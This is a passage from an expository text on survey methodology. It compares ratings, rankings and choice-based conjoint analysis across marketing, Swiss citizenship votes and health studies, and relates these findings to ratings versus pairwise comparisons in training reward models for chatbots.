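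### Tests from the 1990s

In the best-known early comparison, by Elrod, Louviere and Davey (1992), students judged apartments that differed in rent, number of bedrooms, distance from the university and safety. They rated some apartments, chose among others, and then made further choices that the researchers held out to test predictions. The researchers fitted three models to each student's ratings and four logit models to the whole group's first set of choices. Both approaches predicted well what share of students would choose each apartment in the held-out set, and neither was consistently better.

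The apparent tie between ratings and choices may not reflect the question formats alone, because the researchers also analysed the two differently. The ratings models allowed values to differ between students, while the choice models used one set of values for everyone. The advantage of a better question format could have been cancelled out by a weaker estimation method.

Oliphant, Eagle and two colleagues got much the same result in 1992 with road-service insurance, which they described by brand, price and eight optional benefits. Krieger, Green and Umesh (1998), in *Effect of Level of Disaggregation on Conjoint Cross Validations*, argue that both products made the test too easy. Almost everybody prefers a lower rent, a safer building and more benefits. When people agree on which level of each attribute is better, a model with quite inaccurate weights will still pick most of the right options.

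For example, suppose four apartments cover every combination of cheap or expensive and near or far. One student gives low rent a weight of 3 and short distance a weight of 1, and another reverses these weights. Of the six possible pairs, they disagree only about the cheap distant apartment and the expensive near one. A model that gives both students the average weights, 2 and 2, predicts the other five pairs correctly for both. But if one student prefers red cars and the other prefers blue cars equally strongly, the average preference is zero, so the model can't predict either student's choice.

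Krieger and colleagues therefore studied 128 business students' preferences for sporty cars, with four makes and four colours among the attributes. Each student rated 32 cars from 0 to 100. In the holdout task, which they did eight times, the students divided 100 points among four cars by how likely they were to choose each. A pooled model, with one set of part-worths for everyone, missed by 30 percentage points on average. Splitting the students into groups with similar tastes reduced the error to 15 or 20 points, depending on the method, and models of individual students reduced it to below 10. The pooled model and the individual regressions used the same ratings, so the question format can't explain the difference in their errors.

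In a market where tastes differ, the pooled choice models used before hierarchical Bayes would have predicted worse than individual ratings models, even if asking people to choose were the better method. After hierarchical Bayes arrived, studies comparing the two methods could be unfair to ratings, because many researchers still analysed ratings with older techniques.

Vriens, Oppewal and Wedel (1998), in *Ratings based versus choice-based latent class conjoint models*, avoided part of this problem. They analysed both formats with latent class models, which sort respondents into segments and estimate part-worths for each segment, and they controlled for task order. The choice-based models predicted clearly better, both for segments and for the whole sample. The two formats also gave substantially different attribute importances. Vriens and colleagues connect this with the prominence hypothesis,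 which is that people give their most important attribute more weight when choosing than when making a numerical judgment.

### Small differences in 2009

Karniouchina, Moore and colleagues (2009), in *Issues in the use of ratings-based versus choice-based conjoint analysis*, found a smaller gap. Choice-based models had slightly higher hit rates, but the two formats predicted choice shares equally well as long as the researchers left out the option to keep shopping. Both formats also identified much the same products as the most popular. Brand tended to weigh more in ratings and price more in choices. One likely reason is that people can easily compare prices when products are side by side, whereas a brand name brings associations to mind even when they see one product alone.

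Karniouchina and colleagues recommend choice-based surveys with hierarchical Bayes, partly for their hit rates and partly for convenience. If a survey includes an option to buy nothing, analysts can also predict whether the whole market will grow or shrink. Someone interested only in the average importance of each attribute could have used either format.

By 2016 the general view was more favourable to choices than these results suggest. *TCA/HB Compared to CBC/HB for Predicting Choices Among Multi-Attributed Products* (Baier, Pełka and colleagues, 2016) lists seven comparisons, including one by William Moore from 2004, as evidence that choice-based conjoint does better in many cases, especially with hierarchical Bayes. But two of the seven are the apartment and insurance studies, in which the two approaches did about equally well.

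### The cola experiment

The seventh study on the list was their own. In *Ratings-/rankings-based versus choice-based conjoint analysis for predicting choices* (2015), Baier, Pelka and colleagues asked 787 students at two universities near the German-Polish border about cola. The colas varied in brand, flavour, calorie content, caffeine, price per litre and bottle size. In each country, one group sorted 25 colas by preference, and another answered 18 questions by picking one of four colas or none. Everyone then answered the same eight holdout questions, which also let them choose none.

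In the original analysis, choices won clearly in Germany. But the researchers had used hierarchical Bayes for the choices and monotone regression for the rankings, so in 2016 they analysed the rankings with hierarchical Bayes too. This raised the German hit rate for rankings from 62.6% to 64.8%, against 72.6% for choices. The estimation method thus accounted for about 2 of the 10 points between the formats. The full results with hierarchical Bayes for both formats were:

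| Holdout answers counted | Germany, rankings | Germany, choices | Poland, rankings | Poland, choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those that picked a cola | 64.8% | 72.6% | 37.8% | 32.3% |
| All, including refusals | 45.6% | 71.0% | 33.9% | 33.5% |

In Poland the rankings did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both Polish hit rates are poor, since a random guess among four colas would be right 25% of the time. The researchers blame careless answers. About 10% of the Polish students visibly cheated, for example by always picking the first cola, compared with 5% of the German students. The researchers still conclude that choice-based conjoint predicts better, especially when the data are good. A more cautious reading is that choices predicted better in one of the two countries, and that hit rates differed several times more between countries than between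 formats.

The bottom row, where rankings look far worse in Germany, is an unfair comparison. Someone who sorts 25 colas never says which of them they would buy, so the analyst cannot predict a refusal, and every refusal counts as a miss. The two German hit rates for rankings imply that about 30% of that group's holdout answers were refusals. The researchers regard the top row as the fair test.

Price also had a larger share of total importance in the choices than in the rankings. Its share was 3% in the German rankings and 10% in the German choices, and 10% and 19% in Poland. Some of this difference comes from the analysis, because the researchers constrained the price estimates for the rankings but not for the choices. Karniouchina and colleagues found a difference in the same direction.

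### Why a choice holdout favours choice data

In the German data, choices still predict later choices 8 points better than sorting does when both are analyzed with the same estimation method. This could be because choosing reveals people's values more accurately than sorting, or because people who have just answered 18 choice questions answer eight more in the same way.

Suppose a respondent rates chatbot answers one at a time, mostly on accuracy. When the same respondent compares two answers side by side, the difference in length is obvious but finding an error takes effort, so they usually pick the shorter one. A model fit to the ratings will predict that an accurate long answer beats an inaccurate short one, which will usually be wrong when tested on held-out choices. A model fit to the choices will do better on that test, but the ratings model would do better if the held-out data were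 ratings. We couldn't learn from either result how much the respondent values accuracy.

To predict choices from ratings, the analyst also has to assume how differences in rating points translate into choices, for instance that people always pick the profile with the highest predicted rating or that choice shares follow a logit formula. A wrong assumption makes ratings look less predictive than they are. A logit model fitted to choices doesn't need this extra step because it already predicts choices, which are what the holdout tasks record.

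This likeness helps if the researcher wants to predict similar choices outside the survey, such as a shopper picking one cola from a shelf. One merit of choice data, according to Elrod and colleagues, is that choice is usually the behaviour researchers care about. But a survey holdout can't show whether the likeness extends to real choices. Survey answers have to be tested against real behaviour, as in a Swiss study that compared them with votes on citizenship applications.

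A better holdout test would randomly assign people to ratings or choices, fit the same kind of model to both, and then ask everyone for more ratings and choices. If each format best predicted its own kind of answer, the main cause would be the similarity between the tasks. If one format best predicted both kinds, that would be good evidence that it is the better way of asking. The cola re-analysis and the study by Vriens and colleagues made the estimation methods comparable but tested the results on choices.

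Researchers can also combine formats. In *The Effectiveness of Alternative Preference Elicitation Procedures in Predicting Choice* (1993), Huber, Wittink and colleagues reported a large national study in which models built on several kinds of question consistently predicted choices better than models built on one. But the result depends on what researchers add. In *A Comparison of Conjoint Methods When There Are Many Attributes* (1999), Pullman, Dodson and Moore described national parks by 17 attributes and found that judgments of whole profiles predicted choices better than two methods that also used people's direct statements of importance.

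### Ratings and comparisons for reward models

Developers of reward models face a similar choice. They can collect comparisons, or they can ask annotators to rate each response and train the model to predict the rating by regression. For years nobody could compare the two approaches fairly, because public datasets contained either comparisons or ratings, but not both.

In 2024, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues made such a comparison for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2025) by collecting both kinds of answer about the same responses. Annotators first rated two responses to a prompt on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then said which response was better, and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could not declare a tie, but they could say that neither response was valid. Three to five people judged most pairs. The researchers averaged the three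 most similar judgments and removed pairs on which people disagreed widely or had no preference on average, which left 7,118 pairs.

Preferences between two responses correlated strongly (0.90) with the difference in their helpfulness ratings. But the comparisons also revealed differences that a five-point scale is too coarse to show. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

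The researchers trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter language model and tested them on the 2,985 pairs of responses in RewardBench:

| Training data and method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings, regression | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, standard Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, Bradley-Terry weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

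The standard Bradley-Terry model doesn't use information about whether the winner was slightly better or much better. The weighted version multiplies the loss for each pair by a number $m$, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", so a "much better" pair counts as if it appeared three times in the data. This change narrowed the 1.5-point gap between comparisons and ratings by 1.2 points. With a test of this size, chance alone produces errors of about half a point in each score, so the remaining 0.3 points don't show that ratings are better. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little if the training method uses everything the annotators expressed. The way the method uses this information also matters. Another published version subtracts $m$ from the difference in scores inside the Bradley-Terry formula, which forces the model to separate the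 two responses by a larger margin. It scored 91.5, no better than the standard model.

Training on ratings and then on comparisons gave the best result, much as Huber and colleagues found for product surveys. A further adjustment raised the score to 94.1, the highest of more than 140 reward models in October 2024. That ranking is now out of date, but the comparison between formats doesn't depend on it.

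There is little sign that RewardBench favours models trained on comparisons, although we would expect it to, because it consists of pairs and a choice holdout favours choice data. Wang and colleagues trained some models to read both responses together and pick the better one, which is what the test requires, and none scored above 90.0. They suspect that comparing two texts in one step is harder for a model than scoring each separately.

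Training a model on judgments from the same source as the test answers made a large difference to its score. On the difficult chat questions, their best model scored 85.7 and a rival, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, scored 91.4. The two were within 2.2 points of each other on questions where people had decided the correct answer, but the rival led by 11 to 19 points where GPT-4 had decided it. The rival's training data included judgments by GPT-4, so it had probably learned GPT-4's preferences. Its higher score is therefore a poor guide to how well it would predict people's choices.

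Another weakness of the experiment is that every annotator rated both responses just before comparing them, and few people will call a response worse right after rating it higher. This could explain much of the correlation of 0.90 and some of the similarity between the reward models. The cola study avoided this problem by giving each student only one format. People who only make comparisons might focus on other things, as they seem to do with the price of cola.

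Ratings and comparisons also differ in what they show about overall quality. In the cola study, only the choice questions showed whether people would buy anything at all. Here the ratings have a fixed meaning, since a response with the top score is perfectly helpful whatever the alternative was. The comparisons could have provided similar information, because people could answer that neither response was valid, but the researchers excluded those answers from the preference data. Their best Bradley-Terry model gave scores between −33.5 and 2.7, which only have meaning relative to other responses to the same prompt. A developer who wants to discard all unhelpful responses from a dataset can set a threshold for predicted ratings, but not for these scores.

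### Training on ranked choices

A developer could ask annotators to choose among more than two responses instead of rating them. Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, tested how much this helps when a language model learns from the choices directly, without a separate reward model. They generated five responses to each of about 64,000 prompts and ranked them. One training set contained only the best and worst responses, as is common. Another recorded which of the five was best, and a third recorded the best and second best.

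They used two rules to connect values with choices. One was the logit model, which for pairs gives the usual method of direct preference optimisation, and the other was a version of the Mallows model, in which only the order of the options matters. If a set of options has a true order from best to worst, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to $\phi^d$, where $d$ is the number of better options and $\phi$ is a number between 0 and 1. With three options and $\phi = 0.5$, the weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so people choose the best option 57% of the time, the second 29% and the worst 14%. These percentages stay the same whether the best option is slightly or much better than the others, whereas in a logit model they would depend on the size of the difference.

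Tang and Feng trained the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct in each way and compared its answers to 500 difficult technical prompts with those of an early version of GPT-4. An AI judge decided which answer was better, and they repeated the test with a second judge. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won:

| Choice rule | Training data | Judge: GPT-4.1 mini | Judge: GPT-5 mini |
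|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | Best and worst | 32.6 | 25.9 |
| Logit | Best of five | 35.6 | 25.1 |
| Logit | Top two of five | 35.8 | 24.9 |
| Mallows | Best and worst | 36.5 | 27.4 |
| Mallows | Best of five | 36.3 | 25.4 |
| Mallows | Top two of five | 37.2 | 25.8 |

The extra responses improved the logit version by about 3 points under the first judge and made it slightly worse under the second. Each figure has a margin of error of roughly 2 points, so the second judge's scores give no good evidence of a difference. Changing the choice rule had a more consistent effect. With the same best and worst responses, the Mallows model scored 3.9 points higher than the logit model under the first judge and 1.5 points higher under the second.

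Some of that improvement may come from longer answers. On another test, AlpacaEval 2, the Mallows model trained on pairs won 48.7% of comparisons and the logit model won 40.2%. After a correction for length, the Mallows model was behind, at 39.3% against 41.2%. The 2026 version of the paper adds a third language model and tests on unfamiliar kinds of prompts. It reports that ranked-choice training consistently beat the competing methods, but the second judge's results in the earlier version are a reason for caution.

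The experiment can't show whether people give better information when they rank responses than when they compare two, because no people did the ranking. An existing reward model scored all five responses, and Tang and Feng derived each kind of training data from these scores. A human annotator may get tired after reading five responses, or choose between the third and fourth almost at random. Tang and Feng stopped at the top two partly because they expected longer rankings to contain more errors.

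The pairs also matched the best of five responses against the worst, a choice that is usually too one-sided to reveal much, as the formula for the information in a choice implies. A fairer test would give the pairwise method some closely matched pairs, or all ten pairs that five responses can form.

### How much the format matters

In both fields, the gap between formats usually shrank when researchers improved the analysis of the weaker one. Hierarchical Bayes helped the cola rankings a little, and weighting comparisons by strength of preference helped a lot in HelpSteer2-Preference. Neither field has found a format that predicts best in every case. Switching from comparisons to ratings is therefore unlikely to improve a reward model much by itself, but recording how strongly annotators prefer a response takes little extra work and seems to help.

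The quality of the answers has had larger effects. Baier and colleagues conclude from the Polish results that motivating respondents matters more than improving estimation. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in earlier tests from 2024. On the difficult chat questions in RewardBench, reward models built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored no more than 60% after training on three older datasets, and above 80% after training on the ratings in HelpSteer2. In Wang and colleagues' own preference data, agreement between annotators was at first a moderate 0.49, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and rose to 0.88 after they removed outlying judgments and pairs without a clear winner. But some of the disagreement they removed may reflect real differences in what people want, and a model trained on the remaining pairs can't learn about those differences.

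Reward-model researchers have not yet separated the effect of the question format from the effect of similarity between training and test. RewardBench tests models on pairs, and so does *Beyond Pairwise*, which uses an AI system as the judge. Most chatbot users read a single answer and decide whether it is good enough, which is closer to rating than to choosing. To learn which training data serve these users best, a developer could have some annotators only rate responses and others only compare them, train one reward model on each set, and test both against new users' satisfaction with single answers.

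## Can people simply say what matters to them?

A researcher could ask people directly how much each attribute matters to them, instead of inferring their values from judgments of whole options. The answers are called self-explicated weights. Green and Srinivasan describe the basic procedure in *Conjoint Analysis in Marketing* (1990). The respondent rates the levels of each attribute from 0 for the worst to 10 for the best, then divides 100 points among the attributes according to their importance. Multiplying each rating by the attribute's points gives the part-worths, and a profile's utility is the sum of the part-worths for its levels.

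The train traveller from the first example might answer like this:

| Attribute | Points | Level ratings | Part-worths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 45 | 20 euros: 10, 30 euros: 5, 40 euros: 0 | 450, 225, 0 |
| Travel time | 35 | 2 hours: 10, 3 hours: 0 | 350, 0 |
| Changes | 20 | none: 10, one: 0 | 200, 0 |

The fast, direct train at 40 euros scores 350 + 200 = 550, and the slow train with a change at 20 euros scores 450. But the part-worths estimated from whole journeys put the cheaper train slightly ahead. In those estimates, price accounts for 53% of the total importance, travel time for 32% and changes for 16%. The traveller moved about 8 points from price to the other two attributes, which was enough to reverse the prediction.

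### Why stated and derived weights differ

People often make the traveller's mistake. In 1971 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed experiments in which people made many judgments and then estimated how much weight they had given each factor. They overestimated the importance of minor factors and underestimated how much they relied on a few major ones.

People also tend to answer without considering the range of levels. If fares ranged only from 20 to 30 euros, price would make up 36% of the traveller's total importance instead of 53%. Someone asked how important price is may think of all the train tickets they have bought, and give it 45 points whatever the range. Green and Srinivasan recommend asking instead how much it would be worth to move from the worst level in the survey to the best.

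People who score attributes separately may count the same benefit twice. A car buyer might give points to both fuel consumption and economy, for example, whereas someone looking at a whole car can notice that the two overlap. People can also be embarrassed to admit that some attributes matter to them. When a researcher asked MBA students directly what mattered in a job, they ranked salary sixth, but in a conjoint analysis salary came first.

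Green and Srinivasan conclude that, despite these faults, stated weights predict choices about as well as judgments of feature combinations do. They list three early studies in which stated weights predicted worse than judgments of whole profiles and two in which they predicted better. In another study, Srinivasan compared stated weights with a survey from the previous year, in which similar people had ranked combinations of two features at a time. Stated weights predicted slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

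One reason is that whole profiles become hard to judge when they have many attributes, and people start taking shortcuts. Green and Srinivasan therefore recommend whole profiles for up to about six attributes, and stated weights or a combined method for ten or more. But in the national parks study by Pullman and colleagues, whole profiles predicted better even with 17 attributes. Another reason is that many of these tests, like the apartment study, were probably too easy because people agreed on which levels were better.

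People may also know their own weights better than psychologists have assumed. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little access to the causes of their judgments and explain them with plausible theories. Morris, Carlson and colleagues tested this in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), which reports three studies with about 300 people each. Participants made 100 choices between two homes or two films, described by nine attributes, and then reported the weight they had given each attribute. On average, a person's reported weights correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 with the weights fitted to their choices in the two studies of homes, and at 0.57 in the study of films. About half of the people choosing homes had used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. Outsiders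 who saw all of a person's choices described the process less accurately than the person did.

These participants were describing choices they had just made, whereas researchers who use self-explicated weights usually ask before people make any choices. People can also do much worse. Farber (2026) studied 471 people who chose between foods that varied on nine attributes. For only 12.9% of them, the attribute they ranked first was the one that mattered most in their choices, and picking at random would have matched 11% of the time. But each person made just 27 choices, so the estimates of what mattered most were probably often wrong.

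### Correcting stated weights with comparisons

Hybrid methods treat stated weights as a first guess. In a 1981 version, each respondent states weights and then judges three to nine whole profiles from a much larger set. That is too few to estimate one person's part-worths, but researchers can pool the judgments from a market segment to adjust the weights its members stated.

Adaptive Conjoint Analysis corrects each person's weights separately. *History of ACA* (Johnson, 2001) traces the program to computer interviews in the 1970s. Respondents first state which attributes matter to them and how much. The computer uses these answers to choose attributes for the comparisons and to set initial part-worths. Respondents then compare pairs of options on a scale from "strongly prefer left" to "strongly prefer right", and the computer updates the part-worths after each answer.

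A simplified calculation shows how an answer can correct stated weights. Dividing the traveller's points by ten gives weights of 4.5 for price, 3.5 for time and 2.0 for changes, so the expensive train leads by 3.5 + 2.0 − 4.5 = 1.0. Suppose the traveller compares the two trains and mildly prefers the cheap one, which the computer records as a lead of −1 for the expensive train. The computer now looks for new weights $b$ that are close to the stated weights $s$ and also fit this answer. It minimises

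$$\sum_k (b_k - s_k)^2 + \left(-1 - (b_{\text{time}} + b_{\text{changes}} - b_{\text{price}})\right)^2$$

The solution gives weights of 5.0 for price, 3.0 for time and 1.5 for changes, which puts the cheap train ahead by 0.5. These weights have the same proportions as those estimated from whole journeys. Real interviews need more than one answer to reach such weights, and the result depends on how much the analyst trusts the stated weights relative to the comparisons.

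Hybrids had a mixed record in the early tests. In seven comparisons that Green and Srinivasan collected, the 1981 hybrid predicted better than stated weights in six but worse than whole profiles in five. Adaptive Conjoint Analysis did slightly worse than whole profiles in two studies and took longer. Green, Krieger and Agarwal found that it also predicted worse than stated weights alone, which took much less interview time. The comparisons may have added little, or the program may have combined them badly with the stated weights. Johnson later credited the same three researchers with suggestions for combining the two kinds of answer, which led to a major revision of the software.

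*The Effectiveness of Alternative Preference Elicitation Procedures in Predicting Choice*, a national study by Joel Huber and colleagues, was more favourable to hybrids. Adaptive Conjoint Analysis predicted choices better than whole-profile judgments made without a warm-up. The difference disappeared when the researchers added the stated weights from Adaptive Conjoint Analysis to the whole-profile data. Much of the program's advantage therefore seems to have come from those weights. The most accurate predictions combined stated weights, pairs and whole profiles.

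Whole profiles also predicted significantly better when respondents judged them after the other tasks. Practice with the earlier methods benefits the later one, which could confound any test that gives the same people several methods in a fixed order.

A later version of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis relies less on stated weights. It uses hierarchical Bayes and treats the comparisons as the only data, with the stated answers used only as constraints. For example, they can rule out an estimate in which a person prefers a level they called worse. Johnson, who founded the company that sells the software, thought this version so much better that researchers should almost always use it. The tests up to 1993 therefore give little evidence of how well the method can do with modern estimation.

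### Stated priorities and ratings of chatbot answers

Many chatbots let users describe the answers they want. The PRISM data show how well such statements match what people reward, because participants stated their priorities before they rated any responses. In their October 2026 study, Chen and colleagues used the importance scores, from 0 to 100, that participants had given to seven qualities: helpfulness, factuality, fluency, safety, diversity of viewpoints, creativity and agreement with the participant's values.

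Most people said that nearly everything was important. Helpfulness averaged 90, factuality 89 and fluency 87. Only agreement with one's own values was far lower, at 54. The scales let people rate every quality highly, whereas dividing 100 points would have forced them to give up some of one quality for more of another. Chen and colleagues therefore used relative priorities, which measure how far each answer is above or below that person's average.

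They then tested whether people who gave a quality higher priority also rewarded it more in their ratings. The result depended on how they measured the quality in a response:

| Measure of each quality | Extra reward from people with a higher priority |
|---|---|
| One text feature chosen to match the quality | 0.08 |
| A mix of all twelve text features, weighted by how well they predicted people's perceptions | 0.42 |
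| Other participants' average opinion of the model that wrote the response | 0.93 |

The figures are in rating points on the 100-point scale, for a standard increase in both the priority and the quality. The first figure isn't distinguishable from zero. In the planned version of this test, randomly reassigning priorities among people did about as well as using each person's own.

People may still know what they value, because most of the text features were poor measures. The features for factuality (a count of numbers and capitalised words), safety and helpfulness had little connection with how people perceived the responses.

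Other participants' opinions matched stated priorities better than text features did. Someone who gave safety a high priority tended to give higher ratings to models that others considered safe. When Chen and colleagues paired each priority with opinions about a different quality, the average fell to −0.06, so the match wasn't just a preference for generally better models. But these opinions are averaged over many people and cover only the responses they liked best, which may account for some of the advantage. The effect is also modest compared with the 52-point gap between a typical participant's highest and lowest ratings of responses to the same prompt.

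Participants' comments on specific responses were more informative about how much they rewarded length. Those who more often asked for shorter answers in their other conversations rewarded length less. A one-standard-deviation increase in such requests, net of requests for longer answers, lowered the effect of length by 0.8 points, from an average of 5.6. The link held when the researchers used only earlier conversations, but it wasn't clear for requests in the same conversation. Relative priorities for the seven qualities didn't predict how much a person rewarded length.

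Participants also explained why they had chosen their favourite response. Their reasons closely matched the qualities they said the response had, but were almost unrelated to its measured features. A person who called a response factual usually said they chose it for its factuality. People answered both questions together after choosing, so they may have been justifying their choice.

Estimates of what individual people reward were almost impossible to reproduce. Chen and colleagues randomly split each participant's conversations in half and estimated that person's weights for the text features from each half. The two sets of estimates had an average correlation of 0.021. For the reasons people gave, the correlations were between 0.55 and 0.76.

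People may have lasting tastes despite the low figure. A statistical model of the whole sample showed stable differences between people, especially over length, although a method with fewer assumptions was too imprecise to confirm them. In simulations with differences of that size, the correlation between the two halves was still at most 0.044. A median of six conversations per person is too few to measure these tastes reliably, which is also a problem for personalised reward models.

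Stated priorities didn't detectably improve predictions either. A model with no information about the rater ordered 65.8% of new pairs of responses correctly. Adding the rater's written feedback from other conversations raised this by 0.13 percentage points, while switching to a better model, still with no information about the rater, raised it by 1.11 points.

The responses came from late-2023 chatbots. Their median length was 57 words, and a length limit cut off about 13% of them mid-sentence. The preference for longer answers may not hold for current chatbots, because people who want more than 57 words may not want more than 500. The mismatch between abstract priorities and concrete features could well persist, but nobody has repeated the analysis with newer responses.

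### Written principles and rubrics

Developers can also train AI systems on stated values. They write principles or a rubric (a list of criteria for a good response) and have an AI judge apply them. If each criterion has a weight and the judge adds up the weighted scores, the rubric works the same way as self-explicated weights, with the judge rating the levels and the person who wrote the rubric supplying the importances.

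Rubrics can therefore have the same faults. Separate criteria for accuracy and for correct figures may reward the same quality twice. How much responses vary on each criterion also matters, because training depends on differences between responses. If every response meets a criterion worth 40 points, that criterion has no effect, and one worth 10 can then decide which response wins.

The PRISM results suggest that how the judge recognises each quality also matters a great deal. If an AI judge sees longer responses as more factual, as the participants did, a rubric that rewards factuality will also reward length, even if it doesn't mention length. Concrete criteria, such as answering a simple question in under 100 words, make this less likely. The link between people's requests and their ratings suggests that such specific instructions carry information that abstract priorities lack.

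Comparisons can reveal preferences that nobody thought to state, but they can't show which of these preferences people would defend. The MBA students' choices probably predict which jobs they would take better than their stated ranking does, but some students might want a career adviser to follow the ranking, which puts salary sixth. A developer may likewise want a chatbot to admit uncertainty even if annotators tend to pick the more confident answer. The developer can state this in a written principle, whereas a reward model trained only on those annotators' choices would learn to favor confident answers.

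A developer could combine the two sources, as Adaptive Conjoint Analysis does, by starting with the rubric's weights, having people compare responses, and adjusting the weights to fit people's choices. A large adjustment would warrant a closer look, since either the stated weight or the annotators' judgment could be wrong. But this method can only correct the weights of criteria already on the list, and length wasn't among the qualities in the PRISM survey. To find such omissions, the developer could check whether length and other features still help predict people's choices between responses with the same rubric score.

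## Do the estimates match what people really do?

Holdout tasks compare survey answers with other survey answers. To test external validity, researchers need to know what similar people did when the choice was real, and why. Sales figures rarely show why. A shop knows how many people bought a phone, but not whether they bought it for the camera, the price or the advertising, so a sales forecast can be right even if the part-worths behind it are wrong.

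### Citizenship votes in Switzerland

Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities let residents vote on immigrants' applications for citizenship. Voters received a leaflet briefly describing each applicant, then voted yes or no on each one in a secret ballot. Applicants with more yes than no votes became Swiss. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, used these votes as a benchmark. They knew what the leaflets contained, so they could estimate how much each attribute had affected the results, assuming that voters had little other information.

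In 2014 the researchers surveyed 1,979 randomly selected citizens of the same municipalities. Each respondent judged invented applicants in ten tasks. The applicants varied in seven attributes that closely matched those in the leaflets: sex, country of origin, age, years in Switzerland, education, language skills and integration. The researchers randomly assigned each respondent to one of five designs. Some designs described applicants in a vignette, a short paragraph, and others presented the same facts in a conjoint table. Either format could show one applicant at a time or two together. In four designs respondents accepted or rejected each applicant, and in the fifth they had to choose one of two. The main analysis covered respondents aged 30 or over who said they had voted in the referendums.

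In the real votes, origin mattered far more than anything else. Applicants from Turkey or the former Yugoslavia were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands. A high level of education lowered the chance of rejection by about 3 points, and sex, age and length of residence made almost no difference. This pattern was hard for a survey to reproduce because the Swiss constitution prohibits discrimination by origin, which gave respondents a reason to hide such discrimination, and because more than ten years had passed since the votes.

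| Design | Average error, in points | Largest error, in points | Correlation with predictions from the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired conjoint | 2 | 9 | 0.75 |
| Paired conjoint, forced choice | 4 | 21 | 0.58 |
| Paired vignette | 3 | 15 | 0.49 |
| Single conjoint | 5 | 19 | 0.49 |
| Single vignette | 4 | 17 | 0.44 |
| Paired conjoint, forced choice, university sample | 7 | 28 | 0.23 |

The errors are the differences between the survey's and the votes' estimates of 21 attribute effects. For the correlations, the researchers predicted each real applicant's chance of rejection twice, once with the effects from the survey and once with the effects from the votes. Even the predictions based on the votes had a correlation of only 0.58 with the actual results, because the seven attributes don't explain everything about a vote. Predictions based on the paired conjoint survey had a correlation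 of 0.44, fairly close to that ceiling.

The average errors make the weaker designs look better than they were. Most of the 21 effects were close to zero in the real votes, so a survey could get most of them roughly right and still miss the important one. The single vignette had an average error of only 4 points, yet it showed no statistically significant effect of origin. An analyst with only this survey might have concluded that Swiss voters ignored applicants' origins. The paired conjoint survey reproduced the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants almost exactly. It mainly erred by exaggerating the advantages of long residence and perfect German.

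No design predicted the overall rejection rate well. The paired conjoint survey implied that voters would reject about 21% of the real applicants, but they rejected 37%. Only the forced-choice designs came closer, because they fix the rejection rate at 50%. A survey can therefore show quite accurately which attributes count against an applicant while badly underestimating how many applicants voters will reject.

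### Attention and the right respondents

The single vignette looked most like the real leaflets, but it had the lowest correlation of the five designs in the main sample. Similarity between the survey questions and the test seemed to help in the holdout tests, but Hainmueller and colleagues think attention mattered more than similarity in their study.

Satisficing is survey researchers' term for giving an acceptable answer with as little effort as possible. In this survey, the easiest way to do that was to accept everybody. With the single vignette, 72% of respondents did so, compared with 70% for the single conjoint, 63% for the paired vignette and 56% for the paired conjoint. Attributes have no effect on the answers of people who accept everybody, so these respondents pull all the estimates towards zero. The estimated effects of origin shrank almost exactly in proportion to the number of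 these respondents. People who saw pairs spent about 60% more time on the tasks, but were no more dissatisfied with the survey's length or difficulty.

This explanation fits the data, but the study was not designed to test it. Some people may sincerely want to accept every applicant. Seeing two applicants side by side may also make a difference in origin more obvious, even to someone who isn't trying any harder. Random assignment shows that pairing changed the answers, but not why.

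The choice of respondents mattered about as much as the design. When the researchers repeated the forced-choice survey with students and staff at a large university in Zurich, the correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.23, a drop slightly larger than the gap between the best and worst designs in the main sample. These respondents penalised German and Austrian applicants by 10 and 8 points but did not penalise Turkish or Yugoslav applicants at all.

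### Predicting who accepts medical care

Health researchers use choice experiments to forecast how many people will accept a vaccine, test or treatment. *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research* (Zhang, Anh Ho and colleagues, 2025) found 14 studies that compared such forecasts with real choices, and pooled the results of ten. The models correctly predicted the choices of 89% of the people who accepted (the sensitivity), but only 52% of those who declined (the specificity).

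These figures mean that forecasts are worst for services that few people want. Suppose a clinic offers a screening test to 1,000 people and 200 accept. A model with these rates correctly predicts that 178 of them will accept, but it also predicts that 384 of the other 800 will. It therefore forecasts 562 acceptances, nearly three times the true number. If 800 people accept, the same model forecasts 808, which is almost exactly right. An accurate forecast of high uptake is therefore weak evidence that the model can identify who will decline.

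The Swiss respondents erred in the same direction, accepting more applicants than real voters did. In health care, part of the reason may be that people often decline without deciding to. A person who would choose the test in a survey may lose the invitation letter or put off the appointment, and neither can happen when they are only choosing between two described tests.

The results behind these averages vary widely between studies. The 95% confidence interval is 77% to 95% for sensitivity and 32% to 72% for specificity. Most of the studies came from high-income countries. Sensitivity was higher for prevention than for treatment. Specificity was higher when researchers ran the experiments in clinics or used models that let people differ in their values and in their tendency to refuse. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method has reasonable external validity, particularly for predicting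 who will opt in.

*Are Healthcare Choices Predictable?*, by de Bekker-Grob, Swait and colleagues, reports a higher figure. One combination of survey design and model correctly predicted over 93% of individual choices, but it was the best of several, and the choices only mimicked real decisions.

### Giving answers consequences

People who answer an ordinary choice survey neither pay for what they pick nor receive it. Hypothetical bias is the difference between these choices and the ones they make when the consequences are real. For example, people often say they would pay more than they really will. Researchers try to reduce this bias by giving survey answers real consequences, which is called incentive alignment, and they have three main ways to do it.

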